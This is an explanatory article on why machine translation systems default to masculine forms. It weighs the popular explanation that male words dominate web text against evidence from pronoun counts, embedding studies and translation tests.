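# Male defaults in machine translation and the explanation from male-heavy web text

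## Why a translator has to choose a gender

A male default in machine translation is the choice of a masculine pronoun or word form for a person whose gender the source text leaves open. The standard example is the Turkish sentence "o bir doktor". "Bir doktor" means "a doctor", and "o" can mean he, she or it, as the news site Quartz explained in an article on Google Translate. English has no ordinary equivalent of "o" for one person, and translating the sentence as "he is a doctor" adds a gender that the Turkish does not specify. Google Translate used to translate it this way. For a nurse, it used "she", as Johnson, a Google engineer, acknowledged in *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate* (2020).

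Researchers have recorded this pattern for more than ten years, through several generations of translation technology. A popular explanation is that male words outnumber female words on the web, so systems trained on web text learn to default to male words.

Human translators also have to choose a gender when the source text doesn't give one. Daphne du Maurier never reveals the cook's gender in *Rebecca*, but *Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues, 2021) reports that translators into five languages with grammatical gender made the cook either a man or a woman. A single "he" is therefore little evidence of a male default. The problem is a system that repeatedly makes the same choice without any information to support it.

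A translation service can avoid the choice by using singular "they" in English, although readers can take it for a plural, or by showing two translations side by side. Google began showing two in December 2018, so that "o bir doktor" returned both "she is a doctor" and "he is a doctor". In 2020 it extended the feature to translation from Finnish, Hungarian and Persian. But the feature is meant for simple sentences, and the system still has to choose a gender in others.

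### Pronouns into English, nouns out of it

Languages differ in how much they mark gender. Turkish and Finnish are genderless. They have one pronoun for everybody and show gender only in a few words, such as those for "sister" and "brother". English has gendered pronouns but few gendered nouns. Spanish, German and Arabic have grammatical gender, so every noun belongs to a class such as masculine or feminine, and other words have to agree with it. Savoldi and colleagues compare one sentence across all three groups. The Turkish "o iyi bir arkadaş" (he or she is a good friend) doesn't mark gender. English marks it once, in the pronoun. Spanish marks it in the article, the adjective and the noun, with "un buen amigo" for a man and "una buena amiga" for a woman.

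A translator has to supply a gender whenever the target language marks more of it than the source does, and English can be either the source or the target. Translating from Turkish into English means choosing between "he" and "she". Translating from English means choosing the gender of nouns and adjectives. *Bias in Machine Translation*, from the trade publication Slator, gives the example of "doctor", which must become "Arzt" or "Ärztin" in German. "The professor helped the kid" requires two choices in Spanish, "profesor" or "profesora" and "niño" or "niña". Even "I am happy", which doesn't mark gender in English, must use either "contento" or "contenta" in Italian.

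The two directions should be treated separately because they test different explanations. A count of "he" and "she" on English web pages bears directly on how the Turkish pronoun is translated, but not on the choice between "Arzt" and "Ärztin", where the relevant counts are of German nouns. Languages with grammatical gender also tend to have a generic masculine, a masculine form conventionally used for mixed groups and people of unknown gender, so a masculine noun in the output may partly reflect grammar as well as frequency.

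Most of the research concerns the noun direction. Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues (2025), in *A decade of gender bias in machine translation*, reviewed 133 papers and found English paired with German in 58, French in 47 and Spanish in 46, mostly with English as the source. Newer work has changed the source language more often than the kind of test. For example, *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?* (2025) tested six systems translating from German into seven languages with grammatical gender, including Spanish, Arabic and Russian. There is less evidence on the pronoun direction, which the popular explanation is usually about.

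### What translation systems learn from

The classic training material of a neural translation system is parallel text, that is, sentences paired with their translations. Training goes through the pairs one at a time:

1. The source sentence enters the system as a string of words or pieces of words.
2. The system computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary as the first word of the translation. For "o bir doktor" a well-trained system would put most of the probability on "he" and "she".
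3. The training program compares those probabilities with the word in the human translation and adjusts the system's internal numbers, so that this word becomes a little more probable next time.
4. The same happens for the second word, with the source sentence and the first word of the human translation as given, and so on to the end.

In symbols, for a source sentence x and a translation made up of the words y₁ to yₙ, the system computes

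p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

and training raises the logarithm of this product, summed over all the pairs. When someone later uses the system there is no human translation to compare with, and a further step, decoding, turns the probabilities into one output sentence.

Step 3 has a consequence for gender. Suppose a human translator translated "o" as "he" because the previous sentence named a man. If the training data contains the pair without that previous sentence, it matches "o" with "he" but leaves out the reason. The translation is correct, but training on it leads the system to associate a gender-neutral pronoun with "he".

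A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, also learns by predicting the next word, in much the same way but from different material. According to a 2025 review by Savoldi and colleagues, such models train mostly on monolingual text, which has no source sentence attached. The text is sometimes in several languages, but one can dominate, as English reportedly does in the data for Meta's Llama 3, at around 95 percent. To get a translation, a user writes a prompt containing the request and the foreign sentence, and the model predicts what comes next. Developers usually add a stage of instruction tuning, in which the model trains on sample requests with good answers, and they may mix in some parallel text. The Tower models, for example, began as Llama 2, a general-purpose model. Their developers continued training it on monolingual and parallel text together, then tuned one version,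 TowerInstruct, on translation tasks.

This difference matters a lot for the explanation from web text. A language model can pick up a preference for "he" from English pages that have nothing to do with translation, while a classic neural translator can pick it up from the web only through parallel text collected there.

### Three kinds of error

What people call gender bias in translation covers at least three different faults.

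A translation system can default to the male form when the source has no gender cue, meaning nothing that shows the person's gender. *Translate With Care* (Zahraei and Emami, 2025) includes a Finnish sentence about a duke and a duchess on tour, which continues "hän pitää valokuvaamisesta", "he or she likes photography". Google Translate and GPT-4 both returned "he likes photography". The sentence gives no reason to choose the duke over the duchess, and photography isn't an exclusively male interest.

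When the source gives no cue to gender, a translator that follows stereotypes can choose the feminine. In February 2025 Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues entered the Finnish "Hän on lääkäri. Hän on sairaanhoitaja" into DeepL and Google Translate and got back "He is a doctor. She is a nurse." A general preference for the masculine would have produced "he" twice. The Finnish pronoun is the same in both sentences, so only the occupation can account for the switch.

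In the remaining kind of case, the source shows the gender but the translation still gets it wrong. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of English-to-Italian translations that ChatGPT produced in September 2025. A housekeeper called "he" in the English became "la governante", a woman, and a farmer called "she" became "il contadino", a man. The housekeeper error must come from a stereotype overriding the pronoun. The farmer error could come from either a stereotype or a male default, and one sentence is not enough to tell which.

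Zahraei and Emami built 3,950 test items in Turkish, Finnish, Persian, Indonesian, Estonian and Azerbaijani, each of which mentions a man and a woman and then uses a genderless pronoun. In some, there is no way to tell who is meant. In others, a stereotype might sway the choice, as when "Sally and Adam are rivals" is followed by a sentence saying that one of them runs faster. The table gives the share of English translations with each pronoun; the rest used "they", "one" or other renderings.

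| Type of sentence | Google Translate: he / she | GPT-4: he / she |
|---|---|---|
| No way to tell who is meant | 68% / 29% | 50% / 32% |
| Leadership | 84% / 14% | 77% / 18% |
| Traits seen as feminine | 71% / 25% | 53% / 35% |

"He" leads in every row, even the last, where a stereotype should favour "she", and this looks like a default. The lead is considerably wider in the sentences about leadership, which looks like a stereotype on top of the default. Oddly, the figures for traits seen as feminine are about the same as for the neutral sentences. The evidence is limited because the GPT-4 here is a version from 2023, and because each sentence includes both a man and a woman, so choosing a pronoun also means guessing which of them is meant, unlike in "o bir doktor". Still, the default and the stereotype show up as separate effects, and an explanation of one need not explain the other.

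### The default in recent tests

For the noun direction, *ConGA* (Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti, 2026) looks most closely at people mentioned without a gender cue. It is a set of rules for recording where gender enters a translation from English into Italian. Its test sentences come from TED talks, whereas most tests of this kind use constructed sentences. The translations come from mBART, a multilingual neural translator, and TowerInstruct-7B, the tuned language model described above.

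A trained linguist tagged the English words for people as masculine, feminine or ambiguous. "I", "you" and roles such as "parent" count as ambiguous unless something else in the sentence shows the person's gender. Most proper names also count as ambiguous, even those like "Maria" that many readers would take as a cue. The annotators accept a name as evidence only when it belongs to a well-known public figure whose gender they can check. In the Italian, the linguist tagged only words whose form shows gender, which excludes words with one form for both genders, such as the adjective "sensibili".

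Of the 1,559 tags in the English, 909 were ambiguous. The Italian then came out like this:

| What happened to the person's gender | TowerInstruct | mBART |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous became masculine | 215 | 221 |
| Ambiguous became feminine | 35 | 29 |
| Feminine became masculine | 8 | 25 |
| Masculine became feminine | 0 | 2 |

When the models gave an ambiguous person a gender, TowerInstruct used the masculine 86 percent of the time and mBART 88 percent. These 250 cases per model are not a share of the 909, because the comparison is by person and the tags are by word. Italian often forces a translator to choose a gender, but nearly half of all the people in the English sentences have no gendered counterpart in the Italian, partly because Italian normally drops its subject pronouns.

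The choices are not always consistent, even within a sentence. In translating "you're still dry, you're just being nice", said to one person in a talk, TowerInstruct used the feminine "asciutta" for "dry" and the masculine "bravo" for "nice". Errors that contradict a gender cue are much rarer, and almost all use masculine forms for women. In a sentence about women who had to leave work once they married, because "the husbands wouldn't let them work", both systems correctly used the feminine "sposate" for "married" but then referred to the same women with "li", the masculine "them".

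It is harder to say how much of the 86 percent is troubling bias, because *ConGA* counts every masculine form as masculine, including the plural that Italian grammar prescribes for groups of unknown make-up. For example, when a speaker said of unnamed people that "they were completely convinced of his guilt", both systems used the masculine "convinti", as most Italians would. Rescigno and colleagues do not separate such cases from the rest.

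Manna and colleagues tested TowerInstruct on material where those plurals should matter less. They took a standard set of English sentences about people in different occupations, replaced "he" and "she" with "they", and looked at the Italian occupation nouns. Among the nouns whose gender their software could detect, 75 percent were masculine. They use the term "prior bias" for the split between masculine and feminine that a model produces when the source has no gender cue. The figure is lower than the one in *ConGA*, which may be due to the plurals or simply to the different sentences. Three to one is still a strong default, though here too some of it could reflect the convention of using the masculine for one person of unknown gender.

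Both systems in *ConGA* are fairly old and small. In *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026) tested stronger ones on Basque, which has no grammatical gender or gendered pronouns. They used fifteen systems, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Google Translate, to translate 1,827 Basque sentences that mention occupations into Spanish and French, then compared the gender of the resulting job nouns with employment statistics for the Basque Country. Every system produced more masculine forms than expected from the statistics. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 date from 2025, so the result does not cover the newest models, but it shows that the masculine default was not limited to early Google Translate or small open models.

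## The explanation from web text and the four claims it rests on

The explanation from web text goes back to a few newspaper interviews that Londa Schiebinger, a historian of science at Stanford University, gave in Madrid in March 2011. When she got home, she put the published articles through Google Translate. The English version referred to her with "he says", "he wrote" and, occasionally, "it says" (Schiebinger, 2014, *Gendered innovations*).

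Spanish speakers usually drop the subject pronoun, so "dice" can mean "he says" or "she says", and a translator into English has to choose, as with the Turkish "o". But these articles did contain gender cues. Language Insight's *Machine translations accused of sexism* mentions her first name and feminine descriptive words, and reports that in an interview from *El País*, Google Translate still referred to her as a man twice and its competitor Systran did so three times. Google's engineers told the technology site Co.Labs, in an article that Llengües i llengua reposted as *Google Translate's Gender Problem* (2013), that their system looked at one sentence at a time, so it couldn't use a cue in one sentence to translate a verb in the next.

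Schiebinger directs Gendered Innovations, a project that began at Stanford and looks for research and products that would improve by taking sex and gender into account. The project published a case study of the problem in 2013. Its summary, *Machine Translation*, describes a system that finds every match for a phrase in large collections of bilingual text and picks one partly by its frequency. Masculine pronouns are too common in the training text, so the system overuses them. This version of the explanation gives no ratio, and it concerns training text, not the web as a whole.

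Schiebinger (2014) gave the shorter version in a March column for the journal *Nature*, writing that Google Translate defaults to the masculine pronoun because "he" is more common on the web than "she". The 2025 review by Savoldi and colleagues opens with this column and uses it as the starting point for a decade of research.

### A ratio from books

Later versions of the explanation include a figure for the imbalance. Gendered Innovations' *Machine Learning* puts the ratio of "he" to "she" on the web at 2 to 1. Schiebinger said in a Mètode interview, *There is an unconscious gender bias in the Google algorithm*, that "he said" appears on the web four times more than "she said". Neither source gives a count of web pages with its figure.

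Both numbers are already in the *Nature* column, where they describe books. They come from *Male and Female Pronoun Use in U.S. Books Reflects Women's Status, 1900–2008* (Twenge, Campbell and Gentile, 2012), which counted pronouns in nearly 1.2 million American books. The data came from Google Books, the collection behind Google's Ngram tool, which charts how often words occur in print. The study compared "he", "him", "his" and "himself" with "she", "her", "hers" and "herself". From 1900 to 1945, the books had 3.5 male pronouns for every female one. The ratio rose to 4.5 in the 1950s and early 1960s and fell to 2 by the 2000s.

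So 4 to 1 and 2 to 1 are roughly the high point and the end point of a single series about books, and descriptions of them changed as people repeated them. Schiebinger (2016), in *Gendered Innovations*, an article for a women-in-science magazine, calls the series the ratio of "he said" to "she said", although the article's graph counts all forms of both pronouns. She used the same wording in a 2019 talk in São Paulo, which Arantes (2019) reported in *Gender and sex analysis opens up new horizons for research and innovation*. Zou and Schiebinger (2018), in *Design AI so that it's fair*, apply the 2 to 1 ratio to "English corpora" in general and say it drives the male default.

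The explanation therefore lacks a measurement of the web, though it could still be right. Because books and web pages come from overlapping groups of writers, a ratio of 2 to 1 in recent books is some reason to expect a ratio above 1 online. But the web's ratio could easily be different, because it depends on what people write about. A linguist who repeated the count in Language Log's *Historical culturomics of pronoun frequencies* pointed out that more romance novels and fewer collections of sermons would change the ratio even if no author wrote any differently. A second collection of American texts showed a similar rise and fall, so the trend is probably real. The frequency of "he said" is even further from what Twenge and colleagues counted, because it depends on whom writers quote.

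The same blog post shows that the ratio fell mainly because "he" became rarer. Use of "he" fell by about 36 percent between the first two decades of the twentieth century and the last two, while use of "she" rose by only about 5 percent. Writers may have stopped using "he" for people in general, though the linguist was unsure how much this contributed. If they did, part of the old 4 to 1 ratio came from uses of "he" that didn't refer specifically to men, and the same could be true of any ratio measured on the web.

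### Four claims in one sentence

"Google Translate says 'he' because the web does" sounds like one claim, but it combines four:

1. Male words outnumber female words on the web.
2. The text that translation systems learn from has the same skew.
3. Training and decoding turn the skew into a preference for "he" when the source has no gender cue.
4. The effect is strong enough to account for "he" even in occupations held mostly by women.

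If the first three claims are true, web text contributes to the male default, and the same system trained on more balanced text would choose "he" less often. But that contribution could be small. The fourth claim is needed to say that web text explains the default, which means that the skew predicts roughly how often systems choose "he", and for whom, and that grammar, convention and system design account for little of the default.

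Testing the first claim, that web text is male-heavy, requires counting male and female words across a broad sample of web pages and stating the language, the date and the exact words counted. A male-to-female ratio near 1 would refute the claim, and a ratio above 1 only on certain kinds of page, such as sports news, would weaken it considerably. For translation out of English, the relevant count is of words in the target language.

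**The training text.** Which text influences a translation depends on the type of system. When Schiebinger translated her interviews, Google Translate was a statistical system, which neural systems later replaced. As she explained to Co.Labs, such systems used parallel text to find possible translations of each phrase, and a large amount of text in the target language alone to help with grammar and word order. A surplus of "he says" could therefore influence the translation of "dice" through both human translations of the word and ordinary English that was never translated. Classic neural systems learn mainly from parallel text, and large language models mainly from untranslated text.

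The second claim therefore needs counts from the text that developers used for training, after selecting and filtering it. For parallel text, the most useful count would be how often human translators turned a word like "dice" or "o" into "he" and how often into "she". Evidence that the training text was much more balanced than the web would weaken the claim, as would finding the same default in systems trained on balanced text. Outsiders often can't check because, as Savoldi and colleagues note in their 2025 review, the training data of large language models are enormous and developers often don't disclose them.

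**Training and decoding.** A skew toward "he" in the text does not automatically make a system choose "he" every time. When the ratio of "he" to "she" is 2 to 1, "he" makes up 67 percent of the two pronouns, and at 4 to 1 it makes up 80 percent. A system that only reproduced the 2 to 1 ratio would still write "she" a third of the time. In 2014 Schiebinger complained that Google had "wiped out 40 years of revolution in language" with one algorithm, but text at 2 to 1 couldn't do that on its own. Some further step in training or decoding would have to make the system choose "he" almost every time.

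She suggested one in the Mètode interview. If "he said" is the more common phrase, a machine that always chooses it will be right more often than not. Zou and Schiebinger argue more generally that models are trained to maximize overall accuracy, which favours whichever group appears more often in the data. They also argue that translations with extra "he"s end up on the web and add to the skew, but the third claim doesn't depend on this.

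The best evidence for the third claim would be an experiment that changes only the ratio in the training text and finds that the output changes with it. If the output didn't change, the claim would be doubtful. If two systems learned from the same text and one had a much stronger default, the text could still be contributing, but the difference would have to come from the design of the systems.

**Occupations held mostly by women.** The fourth claim is the hardest to satisfy, because a system doesn't see pronouns in isolation. It also learns which words occur near them. The balance of pronouns near the name of an occupation depends on two things:

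"he" per "she" near the occupation = overall pronoun ratio × (share of all "he"s that are near it ÷ share of all "she"s that are near it)

Suppose, to take invented numbers, that an occupation appears near 1 in every 10,000 uses of "he" and 4 in every 10,000 uses of "she". If the text has twice as many "he"s as "she"s overall, the occupation appears near one "he" for every two "she"s, and a system that followed these counts would choose "she". At a ratio of 4 the counts would be equal, and above 4 the system would choose "he", even though the occupation is much more closely linked with women. The confusion over the books figure therefore matters, because the choice of pronoun can depend on whether the true ratio for the training text is closer to 2 or to 4.

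To support the fourth claim, researchers would have to find that translations of such occupations use "he" about as often as these counts predict. If a system chose "he" for an occupation that appears mostly near "she" in its training text, that would be evidence against the claim. The overall ratio could explain that choice only if the system gave the ratio more weight than the occupation itself.

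Employment statistics alone can't show whether Google Translate's output favors men more than the web text does. Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018), in *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, put job titles into simple sentences in twelve genderless languages and compared the English pronouns from Google Translate with the proportion of women in each group of occupations. "She" appeared less often than the employment figures would suggest. But the text could underrepresent women to the same extent, if people write less about women in a job than their numbers would warrant.

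One overall ratio also cannot explain the feminine translations. According to the Co.Labs article, Google Translate in 2013 translated "a defendant" into German as the masculine "ein Angeklagter" but "a nurse" as the feminine "eine Krankenschwester", the same kind of split as with the Finnish doctor and nurse.

### Causes besides the text

The 2013 case study warned that balancing the pronouns in the training text wouldn't fix the translations, because the system would then give both women and men the wrong gender at random. It proposed an algorithm that works out the gender of each person in the text. The one-sentence version of the explanation omits this warning, which limits how much web text can explain. A surplus of "he" may be why a system picks "he" when it guesses, but the system has to guess only because it can't work out the person's gender from the text. Schiebinger's interviews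 contained that information, and a system that could use it would not have needed a default.

The problem was difficult to fix. Schiebinger presented it at a workshop in 2012, where the language-processing experts listened for about 20 minutes and said, "We can fix that!" By 2016 she was reporting that a Stanford laboratory had worked on it for a year and given up.

In their 2021 survey, Savoldi and colleagues divide the causes of gender bias in translation into three categories taken from a 1996 work by Friedman and Nissenbaum. They treat the categories as points on a continuum, so one error can have causes in more than one category.

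Pre-existing bias, which covers the first two claims, comes from society and its institutions and reaches the system through the text. Savoldi and colleagues object to the phrase "training data bias" as too vague, partly because the problem isn't only one of quantity. They cite a search of a text collection that found 155 cases of "female doctor", "woman doctor" or "lady doctor" and only 14 of "male doctor". Writers seem to add the label when a doctor is a woman because they expect readers to assume a man. The 155 phrases are evidence of a male default in the writing, but a tally of male and female words would miss it because each phrase adds to the female count.

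The third claim falls under technical bias, which comes from the way people build, train and test a system. One experiment in the survey compared multilingual systems that use the same components for every language with systems that have separate components for each. The shared components kept less information about gender, which made feminine forms less likely. Testing can hide such problems, since a system that favors the masculine will score well on a test set with the same imbalance as the training text. Savoldi and colleagues conclude that data alone don't explain why models exaggerate the inequalities in their training text. If they are right, web text could explain much of the male default but not all of it.

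Emergent bias appears when people use a system in circumstances its designers didn't plan for, or when expectations change. For years Google Translate gave a single Italian translation for "professor", the masculine "professore", and it added the feminine only after users had become more sensitive to the issue. Changing expectations help to explain why people came to see a default that once drew little comment as a fault, but not so much why the system produced "professore".

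By 2025 Savoldi and colleagues were more sceptical of technical accounts. Of the 108 papers in their review that explicitly dealt with gender bias, 50 treated it as purely a matter of data or of differences between languages. The reviewers think this neglects the social side, and they argue that no single technical fix is likely to work, partly because researchers don't agree on what an unbiased system would do. Their argument is mainly about remedies and harms, and it's compatible with web text being a major cause of the male default.

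Their review also found the masculine default in statistical systems, neural systems and large language models. This fits an explanation from text, since all three learn from what people have written, but it fits an explanation from grammar and convention about as well, since all three translate into the same languages.

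## Do male words outnumber female words on the web?

In English, male pronouns outnumber female ones. About 1.8 times as many web pages contain "he", "him", "his" or "himself" as contain "she", "her", "hers" or "herself". This is close to the 2 to 1 ratio that earlier writers took from books, but it is a ratio of pages, and the ratio of words could be higher or lower.

People cite two measurements as proof that web text is male. One is a count of male words, such as "he" and "man". The other measures whether ordinary words, such as "computer" or "tomorrow", appear in contexts more like those of male words or those of female words. Only the count directly tests whether male words outnumber female ones. Neither result implies the other. For example, a text could use "he" and "she" equally often and still mention computers mostly in sentences about men.

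### Pronouns in web text

Most counts come from research on large language models, whose developers sometimes describe their training text. *ROBBIE* (2023), a study of bias in such models, covers four public collections of English text. The largest, with 642 million documents, is a cleaned version of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that many developers train on. The researchers counted the documents that contained a male pronoun and, separately, those that contained a female pronoun, so a document could be in both counts. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on the model of that name, gives the same kind of count for the model's English training text, and *ROBBIE* quotes one that Google published for its model PaLM.

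| Text | Documents with "he" words | Documents with "she" words | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, cleaned | 47.9% | 26.6% | 1.8 |
| Llama 2 training text | 50.7% | 28.5% | 1.8 |
| PaLM training text | 30% | 14% | 2.1 |
| OpenWebText2 | 52.5% | 23.6% | 2.2 |
| English Wikipedia | 39.5% | 14.4% | 2.7 |
| Hacker News | 27.3% | 7.2% | 3.8 |

The Llama 2 percentages leave out the quarter of documents that have no "he", "she" or "they" words, but this doesn't change the ratio.

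Every ratio is well above 1, so the claim holds for English pronouns. The ratio depends heavily on the subject matter, as the linguist on Language Log warned about books. It is highest for Hacker News, a site where programmers share and discuss links. Wikipedia's is high too, likely in part because it has far more articles about men. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that fewer than 18 percent of Wikipedia's biographies are about women. OpenWebText2 consists of pages that Reddit users linked to. Common Crawl is the broadest of the six, so its 1.8 is the best single figure for the English-language web.

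### What the counts leave out

In a count of documents, a page with forty uses of "he" and one of "she" adds one to the total for each pronoun. A translation system is trained on all forty uses of "he", so the ratio of uses matters more for training than the ratio of documents. Long documents also pull the document ratio toward 1, because many of them contain both pronouns.

Wikipedia's pronouns have been counted both by use and by document. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (Valentini, Rosati and colleagues, 2022) reports 11.8 million uses of "he" and 3.5 million of "she" in the English edition of April 2021. Adding "him", "his", "her" and "hers" gives 3.2 male pronouns for every female one, compared with a ratio of 2.7 by document in a different copy of Wikipedia. If the rest of the web followed the same pattern, its ratio of uses would be a little above 2,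 but it may not. *Fair Play in the Newsroom* (2025) reports that 60.5 percent of pronoun uses in 10,019 news texts from 2023 were male, or about 1.5 for every female one.

The counts also don't distinguish "he" for a particular man from "he" for God or for people in general. "They" appears in 71 percent of the Common Crawl documents, more than either "he" or "she", but the count doesn't distinguish "they" for one person from "they" for several.

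The most serious gap in the evidence is for languages other than English, whose nouns matter when translating out of English. German makes up only 0.17 percent of the Llama 2 training text and Spanish 0.13 percent, and Meta's pronoun count covers neither. The claim that male words outnumber female words therefore has good support for English pronouns but very little for nouns in other languages.

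### Nouns are more balanced than pronouns

Some female words are more common than their male counterparts. Of the documents in the Llama 2 training text that contain a term for gender or sex, 50 percent contain "female" and 39 percent contain "male". Valentini and colleagues counted 282,000 uses of "female" and 181,000 of "male" in Wikipedia. "Girl" is also more common there than "boy", though "man" is nearly twice as common as "woman". Across these three pairs, plus "son" and "daughter" and "brother" and "sister", male nouns appear 1.4 times as often as female ones, less than half the ratio for pronouns.

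Meta's researchers suggest that "female" may appear more often than "male" because of markedness, the habit of naming a characteristic when it departs from what readers expect, as with "female doctor". If so, counting all gendered words together would hide part of the imbalance, so the pronoun count is more relevant to the choice between "he" and "she".

### Ordinary words that lean male

*Gender Bias in Word Embeddings* (Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues, 2022) contains the best-known figures for the other kind of measurement. A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word. A program learns the numbers from the words that occur nearby, so words used in similar contexts get similar lists. The researchers used two existing sets of embeddings, each with 300 numbers per word. One was made with a method called GloVe from 840 billion words and other tokens of Common Crawl as it stood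 in 2014. The other was made with fastText from 600 billion tokens of the May 2017 crawl.

They scored each word with the Single-Category Word Embedding Association Test, or SC-WEAT:

ES(w, A, B) = [mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B] ÷ standard deviation of cos(w, x) over all x in A and B

- w is the embedding of the word under test, for example "computer".
- A is a set of eight female words: "female", "she", "her", "hers", "woman", "girl", "daughter" and "sister".
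- B is a set of eight male words: "male", "he", "him", "his", "man", "boy", "son" and "brother".
- cos is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.
- The part in square brackets is the word's average similarity to the female words minus its average similarity to the male words.
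- The standard deviation measures how much the sixteen similarities vary. Dividing by it puts all words on a common scale.

A word with a positive score leans female, and one with a negative score leans male. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one, in either direction. As a hypothetical example, if "engine" had an average similarity of 0.20 to the female words and 0.26 to the male words, and the standard deviation were 0.10, its score would be −0.6, a medium male lean.

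The researchers ranked the vocabulary by frequency and worked out what share of the words leaned male:

| Most frequent words | GloVe | fastText |
|---|---|---|
| Top 100 | 93% | 83% |
| Top 1,000 | 77% | 65% |
| Top 10,000 | 65% | 58% |
| Top 100,000 | 55% | 57% |

These figures include every word with a score below zero, however slight the lean. Of the 774 male-leaning words in GloVe's top 1,000, 578 had at least a small effect, but only 178 had a medium or large one. The imbalance remains without the weakest leans, as 83 percent of words with at least a small effect in either direction leaned male.

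Caliskan and colleagues conclude that internet text consists mainly of content and contexts related to men, which goes further than their test supports. Each score compares a word's similarity to two sets of eight words, and doesn't measure how much of the text is about men. The researchers also suggest that the lower fastText figures may reflect better representation of women by 2017. But fastText and GloVe are different methods, so the comparison can't show whether the date or the method caused the difference, and among the top 100,000 words fastText has the slightly higher male share.

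Some words that lean male have no obvious connection to men. When the researchers grouped the most frequent words with at least a medium male lean, they found clusters about sports, engineering, religion and war, as one might expect. They also found a cluster of numbers, dates and units, and another of foreign words such as "que", "del" and "un". They suggest the numbers may reflect an association of men with history and science.

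The foreign words may have a simpler explanation. "He" is also a form of the Spanish verb "to have", and "son" is a common word in both Spanish and French. Both are on the list of male words, so stray Spanish and French text could make "que" and "un" seem more associated with men. *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?* (2024) raises the same problem with "he" in the Pile, another collection of training text. In the Pile, 66 percent of the words in the vocabulary appear near "he" at least sometimes and 44 percent near "she", and Spanish text may account for some of the difference.

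Caliskan and colleagues mention machine translation only in passing, as an everyday use of language technology. They argue that the output of language models will overrepresent a gender linked with frequent words, but they didn't test a language model or a translation system.

### Words for people

In *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022) asked the narrower question of whether writers use words for people more like words for men or more like words for women. They avoided simple counts because "he" could outnumber "she" due to grammatical convention as well as a bias toward men.

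The researchers made lists of 30 words for people, such as "person", "somebody" and "humanity", 38 words for women and 36 for men. Six raters who didn't know the hypothesis checked most of the words for fit. Using fastText embeddings from the May 2017 Common Crawl, the researchers then calculated each people word's average similarity to the words for men and to the words for women. The averages were 0.16 for men and 0.14 for women. Similarities vary little from one people word to another, so relative to that variation the difference is a medium effect of 0.47.

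Words that describe people gave smaller differences in the same direction: 0.29 for a list of 538 personality traits, 0.19 for another list of 178, and 0.26 for verbs such as "love" and "annoy". Words for women were closer to traits that raters considered typical of women than to traits they considered typical of men, but words for men were about equally close to both, a pattern that resembles treating a man as the default for any kind of person.

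The researchers ran several controls:

- They repeated the work with GloVe embeddings and with embeddings from biomedical texts, and found the same pattern.
- They removed "he", "him", "man" and other masculine words that can refer to anyone, together with the matching female words. The main effect fell only from 0.47 to 0.43.
- They left out one word at a time, and no single word accounted for the result.
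- They shuffled the labels "male" and "female" among the gendered words 10,000 times. Random labels rarely gave a difference as large as the real one.

They also report that words for men were not significantly more frequent than words for women in the crawl, which seems to contradict the pronoun ratio of 1.8. The supplement, *Based on billions of words on the internet, PEOPLE = MEN*, explains the test. The researchers ranked the 74 gendered words by frequency and found an average rank of 35.4 for the male words and 39.5 for the female words, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This test gives "laddie" as much weight as "he", although "he" is vastly more common. The typical male word can therefore be about as frequent as the typical female word even if male words are used much more often in total.

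Bailey and colleagues link the bias to translation, writing that it "likely spills over" into systems that use word embeddings. Their example, taken from other researchers' work, is an English sentence about a doctor, a nurse and "her". A translation system made the doctor male in Spanish even though "her" referred to the doctor. The system failed to use a gender cue, which is a different fault from a male default. The idea that the closeness of "person" to "man" makes a translation system choose "he" remains a guess.

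### The objection from word frequency

The share of male-leaning words in GloVe falls steadily from 93 percent of the 100 most common words to 55 percent of the top 100,000. Valentini and colleagues found that the method of measurement produces this slope even in text with no gender associations, though people may also use common words in more male contexts than rare words.

Their measure is the part of the SC-WEAT formula in square brackets, without the division by the standard deviation, and it uses the same sixteen gendered words. That division changes the size of a score but never its sign. The 77 percent is a count of signs, so the objection applies directly to that figure.

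The first analysis used two ready-made sets of embeddings, one from GloVe and one from an older method called word2vec. In GloVe, roughly the 3,000 most frequent words leaned strongly male on average, and rarer words leaned female. In word2vec, the male lean was concentrated in the 100 most frequent words. Training both methods from scratch on English Wikipedia gave similar results.

They then made five shuffled copies of Wikipedia, in which every word appeared exactly as often as before but in a random place. No word in these copies had any real connection with men or women, because its neighbours were random. A sound measure should therefore give an average near zero for common and rare words alike. With both methods, the male lean still grew with frequency, and it was large for words used about 10,000 times or more.

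Their proposed explanation is that embeddings reflect how common a word is as well as which words it occurs with. The male words on the list are mostly more common than the female ones, so other common words end up closer to them. In an extreme case, "hers" appears about 5,700 times in Wikipedia and "him" 1.8 million times, but each counts for one eighth of the average for its gender.

On this account, common words would lean male partly because male pronouns outnumber female ones. The 77 percent would then indirectly reflect the pronoun count, so it shouldn't count as independent evidence that web text is male-heavy.

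Valentini and colleagues compared the embedding scores with a simpler measure based on pointwise mutual information, or PMI, which uses counts of nearby words:

bias of x = log [P(x | female words) ÷ P(x | male words)]

Here P(x | female words) is the chance that a word near a female word is x. Because each chance is calculated separately for each gender's words, a surplus of "he" does not by itself change the result. The earlier formula for the pronouns near an occupation has two parts, the pronoun ratio and the part in brackets. This measure corresponds to the reciprocal of the part in brackets.

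By this measure, Wikipedia's words leaned slightly male at every level of frequency, with no clear trend from rare to common words. Even this lean is doubtful, since it also appeared in the shuffled text. *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?* applied a similar measure to the Pile and found a median of −0.13, again slightly male. So the typical word has little or no special link with either gender, and the pronouns near it should be in roughly the same ratio as in the text as a whole.

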